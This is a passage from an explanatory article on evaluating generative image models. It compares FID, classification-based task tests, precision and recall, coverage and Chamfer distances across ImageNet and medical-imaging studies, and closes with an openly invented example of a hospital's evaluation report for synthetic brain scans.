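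To check this, Shmelkov and colleagues added slight noise to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured an FID of 27.1 between the noisy images and the originals. When they used only 5,000 noisy images, the FID was 29.6. GAN-test accuracy was 95% for both sets, but GAN-train accuracy fell from 91% with the full set to 80% with the smaller one. Someone who saw only the two FIDs could not tell that the second set was missing nine tenths of the images.

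They then compared trained generators on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs:

| Images | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
| SNGAN | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| WGAN-GP, smaller version | 20.6 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| PixelCNN++ | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |

SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP have the same FID, but SNGAN's images make much better training data. Five participants who compared pairs of images also showed no clear preference between the two models. They chose SNGAN in 230 of 500 trials, which is consistent with chance.

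The smaller WGAN-GP has an FID only five points worse, but a classifier trained on its images learned almost nothing. Shmelkov and colleagues attribute this to low image quality. A generator that largely ignored the requested class would also have a tolerable FID and do poorly on both tests.

FID does not always disagree with these tests. On CIFAR-10, it put these four generators in the same order as both GAN-train and GAN-test.

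### Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals ran the GAN-train test on ImageNet and called the result the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on the generated images, and measured its accuracy on the real validation photographs.

One generator was BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN. Its truncation setting limits how far the random inputs can stray from zero, so a low value gives cleaner but less varied images. The other was VQ-VAE-2, which generates a grid of tokens and decodes it into an image. At 256 × 256 pixels, the results were:

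| Training images | CAS | IS | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| Photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.8 |

At the lowest truncation, BigGAN-deep had a higher IS than real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images was right only one time in 20. Across truncation settings, IS had a correlation of −0.86 with CAS, the accuracy of such a classifier on real images, so a better IS usually meant a worse classifier. FID's correlation with CAS was only 0.16.

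FID also ranked VQ-VAE-2 far behind BigGAN-deep, although VQ-VAE-2's images trained the better classifier. FID fails most clearly on the rebuilt photographs. They look nearly identical to the originals and are almost as useful for training, but their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep's images at a truncation of 1.0.

A task test can also show a developer where a generator fails. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real validation photographs in the balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula classes. A separate FID for each class would be unreliable because each class has so few images.

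However, a high CAS does not prove that a generator is good. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorizes the training set gets the same CAS as the real data. A generator that mixes good images with pure noise could also get that score, because the classifier can learn from the good images and the test set contains no noise.

Some newer generators do much better. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet. Its CAS was 65.0% at 256 × 256 pixels and 69.2% at 1,024 × 1,024, compared with 73.1% for real photographs. Adding its images to the real training set also improved several kinds of classifier. When the researchers varied the model's sampling settings, FID and CAS were highly correlated, unlike in the BigGAN-deep experiment. FID may therefore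 be a reasonable guide for tuning some generators, even if it misranks different generators against each other.

Newer text-to-image models do not always produce more useful training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between 2022 and 2025, without further training them on ImageNet. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt. Classifiers trained on these images were less accurate on real photographs when the images came from newer models, even though those models followed prompts better and produced more realistic pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this partly to a narrow range of attractive images and partly to faulty fine texture.

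Longer prompts helped, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model write them by describing real training photographs, which a developer without real data cannot do. Azizi and colleagues found that Imagen produced very poor training data when they gave it only short class descriptions and did not train it further. Fitting the generator to the target dataset therefore seems to matter more than making its images look better.

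### Retinal images

In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested generated images on two tasks in eye medicine. The first was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in colour photographs of the retina. The training set had 78,537 photographs without referable glaucoma and 2,616 with it. Wu and colleagues added 75,921 generated glaucoma images to make the classes equal, then trained two classifiers on the combined set. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of glaucoma cases that the classifier detects with the share of its glaucoma predictions that are correct.

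They repeated this with ten versions of StyleGAN3, saved at different points in training, and seven versions of the diffusion model Medfusion, using 5 to 250 denoising steps.

The second task was to segment, or outline, three layers of the retina in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. A third generator, a diffusion model, produced 200 scans from sketches of the layers, so every scan came with its outlines. Wu and colleagues tried seven different numbers of denoising steps, trained two segmentation networks on each resulting set, and measured the networks' Dice scores on real scans. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

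They compared these results with FID and six related measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often, across all pairs of generator versions, the version with the better distance also gives the better task result. The table below shows some of the published correlations converted to numbers of correctly ordered pairs. "Retinal features" means the Fréchet distance with RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, and FLD is the feature likelihood measure that also penalises copying.

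| Versions compared | Pairs | FID | KID | Retinal features | FLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN3, glaucoma | 45 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Medfusion, glaucoma | 21 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Diffusion model, retinal layers | 21 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

For StyleGAN3, all the measures ranked the versions in almost the reverse order of their usefulness for detecting glaucoma. FID improved from 176 to 17 during training, while the images became less useful. A developer who kept the version with the lowest FID, as many do, would probably have kept one of the worse ones. Changing the features or the formula made little difference, because the seven measures gave mostly similar results.

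The diffusion results are weaker evidence. With seven versions, a measure must order about 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderately useful score could easily fall short. The FIDs for the OCT scans also use only 50 real images. The ten StyleGAN3 versions come from a single training run, so their result may not recur with another GAN.

Wu and colleagues suggest a loss of variety, too few difficult cases and imperfect labels as possible causes, but they do not claim to know the cause. Another possibility is that the classifier easily distinguishes the crude early images from photographs and learns little from them, while convincing but repetitive images mislead it.

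Two other medical studies had mixed results for FID. *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images* (2023) trained segmentation networks on the output of five generators, and neither FID nor IS ranked the generators in the same order as the segmentation results. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) found that FID worked best among the metrics it used to select generated images for training a classifier. With ResNet-50, the images selected by FID gave a score of 0.500, compared with 0.460 for a random selection and 0.571 for real images alone. The score averages over the classes and counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms. This result does not contradict Wu and colleagues', because choosing images from a common pool is a different use of FID from choosing a generator.

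### Blurred tumour boundaries

Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know exactly where a tumour ends. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) blurred only the boundaries of tumours in real brain scans, and separately altered the brightness inside the tumours. They then ran a segmentation network on the altered scans. Because generated scans have no correct outline to compare against, a second network estimated the Dice score from each scan and its predicted outline.

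The estimate fell from 0.948 for intact scans to 0.845 with the strongest blur and 0.881 with the strongest change in brightness. Deo and colleagues report that FID, KID and nearly all the other metrics barely changed.

That is plausible, because a tumour's edge covers few pixels and Inception-v3 averages its responses over the whole image. But the published heatmap doesn't show how small the changes were. The values in each row add up to about zero, which suggests that Deo and colleagues scaled the metrics' changes against one another. One very large change, in the memorization measure C_T, would then make the others look negligible.

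They also tested three kinds of generator on images of blood vessels in the brain. The estimated Dice score was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder and 0.67 for a GAN. The GAN nevertheless scored better than the autoencoder on several distances. For tumour scans, the estimated Dice score was 0.78 for the diffusion model and 0.56 for the GAN.

This test differs from GAN-train because the segmentation network learned only from real scans, so a lack of variety in the generated ones could not harm it. The test therefore missed several serious faults. The estimate was originally 0.907. It was 0.909 when Deo and colleagues replaced 45% of the vessel images with copies of training images, and 0.904 when they removed the rarest arrangement of vessels. FID and KID changed in both cases, but they improved rather than worsening.

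### Precision, recall and their successors

A task result alone may not tell a developer whether to work on fidelity or diversity. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) proposed separate measures of the two in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. They compared two generators of handwritten digits with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic images of only some of the ten digits, while the other seemed to produce poor images of all ten.

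Sajjadi and colleagues group the features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and compare how the two sets are distributed across them. If the real images are split equally between two clusters and the generated images fall in only one of them, precision can reach 1 but recall only 0.5. The values are reversed if the real images fall in one cluster and the generated images are split equally between that cluster and another.

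Most researchers now use a version without clusters, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It draws a ball around each real image in feature space that extends to the image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

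Unusual images get very large balls, which makes both precision and recall too high. Suppose the real images have feature values of 0, 1, 2 and 10, the generated ones have 5, 14 and 17, and k is 1. The nearest real neighbour of 10 is 2, so the ball around 10 reaches from 2 to 18 and contains all three generated values. Precision is therefore 1. The nearest generated neighbour of 5 is 14, so the ball around 5 reaches from −4 to 14 and contains all four real values. Recall is therefore also 1, even though every generated value is at least 3 away from the nearest real one.

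Density and coverage are later alternatives that use only the balls around real images. Density is the average number of balls that contain each generated image, divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. In the example, density is 1 but coverage is only 0.25, because the balls around 0, 1 and 2 contain no generated images.

Drawing the balls around real images also solves another problem. When *M3-Score* removed whole kinds of image from a set, recall rose because the remaining images were farther apart and so had larger balls, while coverage fell, as it should.

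Vashist and colleagues showed in November 2026 that coverage can fail too. They arranged real and generated points as two clearly different pentagons in a plane. With k = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all still 1, and density is 2.5. The pentagons also share a mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is zero.

They then damaged 5,000 photographs by adding noise to their compressed representation in Stable Diffusion. Although the damage was plainly visible, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 between the weakest and strongest noise, while coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.99 and density from 1.21 to 1.18. Damage is harder for the ball measures to detect in this test than in an ordinary evaluation, because each damaged image had its own original in the reference set and only had to stay inside that original's ball.

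Precision and recall also depend on k. For one ImageNet generator, raising k from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and recall from 0.44 to 0.70, so published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same k.

Vashist and colleagues instead use the Chamfer distance, which is based on distances to nearest neighbours rather than on balls. In the one-dimensional example, Chamfer-Fidelity, the average distance from a generated value to the nearest real one, is 4.67. Chamfer-Coverage, the average distance from a real value to the nearest generated one, is 4. In the noise experiment, Chamfer-Fidelity worsened steadily from 31.4 to 35.0.

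However, Chamfer-Coverage worsened by almost exactly the same amount, even though the noise was meant to damage quality and not variety, so the two numbers are not fully separate. Chamfer-Fidelity can also give better scores to typical images than to real ones. With Inception features, 10,000 images from the generator iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 and 10,000 real photographs scored 10.59, where lower is better. This is probably because real photographs include unusual images with no close neighbour. Copying the reference images would give a perfect score of zero.

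Even so, the Chamfer distances can show problems that FID does not. After the generator JiT-H was trained on the Fréchet distance with Inception features, its FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39, but both Chamfer distances, computed with DINOv2 features, got worse. The training also cut the number of network evaluations per image from 99 to one, which probably contributed to the worse Chamfer distances.

### Objections to task tests

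Training a classifier takes longer than computing an FID. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals estimated that computing one CAS cost about $15 if it ran for ten hours, or $85 if it ran for 45 minutes. That is little compared with the cost of training a large generator, but it adds up when a developer checks dozens of versions. Wu and colleagues suggest cheaper, partial task tests for this. Developers can also use FID or KID to discard obviously broken versions and run the full test on the rest.

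The result may also depend on which classifier the researcher trains. Shmelkov and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 test with random forests, a much simpler method. Accuracy for SNGAN fell from 45.0% to 15.2%, but the order of the four GANs tested stayed the same. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* compared 15 training sets on two neural networks and found a rank correlation of 0.90. But with ResNet-50, a different training set was best for each of the seven classes of lesion, so the set with the best average may not be the best for the class that matters most.

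A more serious limitation is that results for one use do not carry over to others, even closely related ones. When Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier on generated images added to the real ImageNet photographs, rather than on generated images alone, the ranking changed. BigGAN-deep's least varied images, which were nearly useless on their own, improved accuracy by about 0.2%. Its more varied images and those from VQ-VAE-2 made the classifier worse. Apparently, clean, typical images can help a little when real photographs supply the variety.

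Unrealistic images can score well on task tests. Shmelkov and colleagues turned up to 20% of the pixels in each training image into salt-and-pepper noise, which barely affected GAN-train but reduced GAN-test from 82% to 15%. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gave generated images an artificial style, which worsened their FID. Classifiers trained only on generated images were most accurate when 80% of those images were stylized. This isn't a fault if the images are only for training, but a good training result does not show that they are realistic enough for teaching medical students.

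### A combined report for synthetic brain scans

Suppose a hospital wants to add generated MRI scans to the training data for a network that outlines brain tumours. It has one real scan from each of 4,000 patients. It uses 2,000 to train the generator and the segmentation network, 1,000 as the reference set, and 1,000 to test the segmentation network. It trains the generator five times with different seeds. The results below are invented, but they show how the checks fit together:

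| Check | Generated scans | Comparison | Can catch | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KID, 1,000 scans per set | 0.012 ± 0.002 over five training runs | 0.000 ± 0.001 for real training scans | A broad difference from real scans | Small lesions, copying, the kind of fault |
| Density and coverage, k = 5 | 1.20 and 0.70 | 1.00 and 0.97 for real training scans | Missing variety, images far from real ones | Local errors, copying |
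| Search for copies among 20,000 scans | 12 confirmed | None among the reference scans | Exact and close copies | Scans that combine parts of several patients |
| Dice score on test patients, all tumours | 0.83 with generated scans added | 0.80 with real scans only, 0.81 with rotated copies added | Scans that don't help this task | Copying, unrealistic scans that help anyway |
| Dice score, small tumours only | 0.61 | 0.64 and 0.65 | Harm that the average hides | Groups that nobody tests separately |
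| Blind review by three radiologists | Impossible anatomy in 9 of 100 | 1 of 100 real scans | Wrong anatomy, blurred tumour edges | Missing variety, rare errors |

The baselines matter as much as the generator's scores. *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026), for instance, reports an FID of 10.98 between two sets of 3,000 real images, so readers can see how much of a generator's score is due to sample size. It also compares generated images with duplicates of the real ones, an easy alternative that any generator should beat.

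In the hospital's report, KID shows that the generated scans differ from real ones by more than chance would explain. The high density and low coverage suggest that the generator produces too many typical scans, which could explain why the network got better on average but worse at outlining small tumours. After removing the copies, the hospital could use the scans to train a network for large tumours, but it should not use them for small ones. The copies are also a reason not to publish the dataset, because the search for copies may have missed some. The anatomical errors rule out using the scans for teaching.

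Some failures would pass every check in the table. If a fault occurs in one generated scan in 200, there is a 61% chance that reviewers who see 100 generated scans won't see a single example of it, and the fault would hardly affect the other results. If all 4,000 patients were scanned on the same machine, the generated scans, the reference set and the test scans would all share that machine's peculiarities. The hospital would need scans from another machine to find out whether the trained network works on them.
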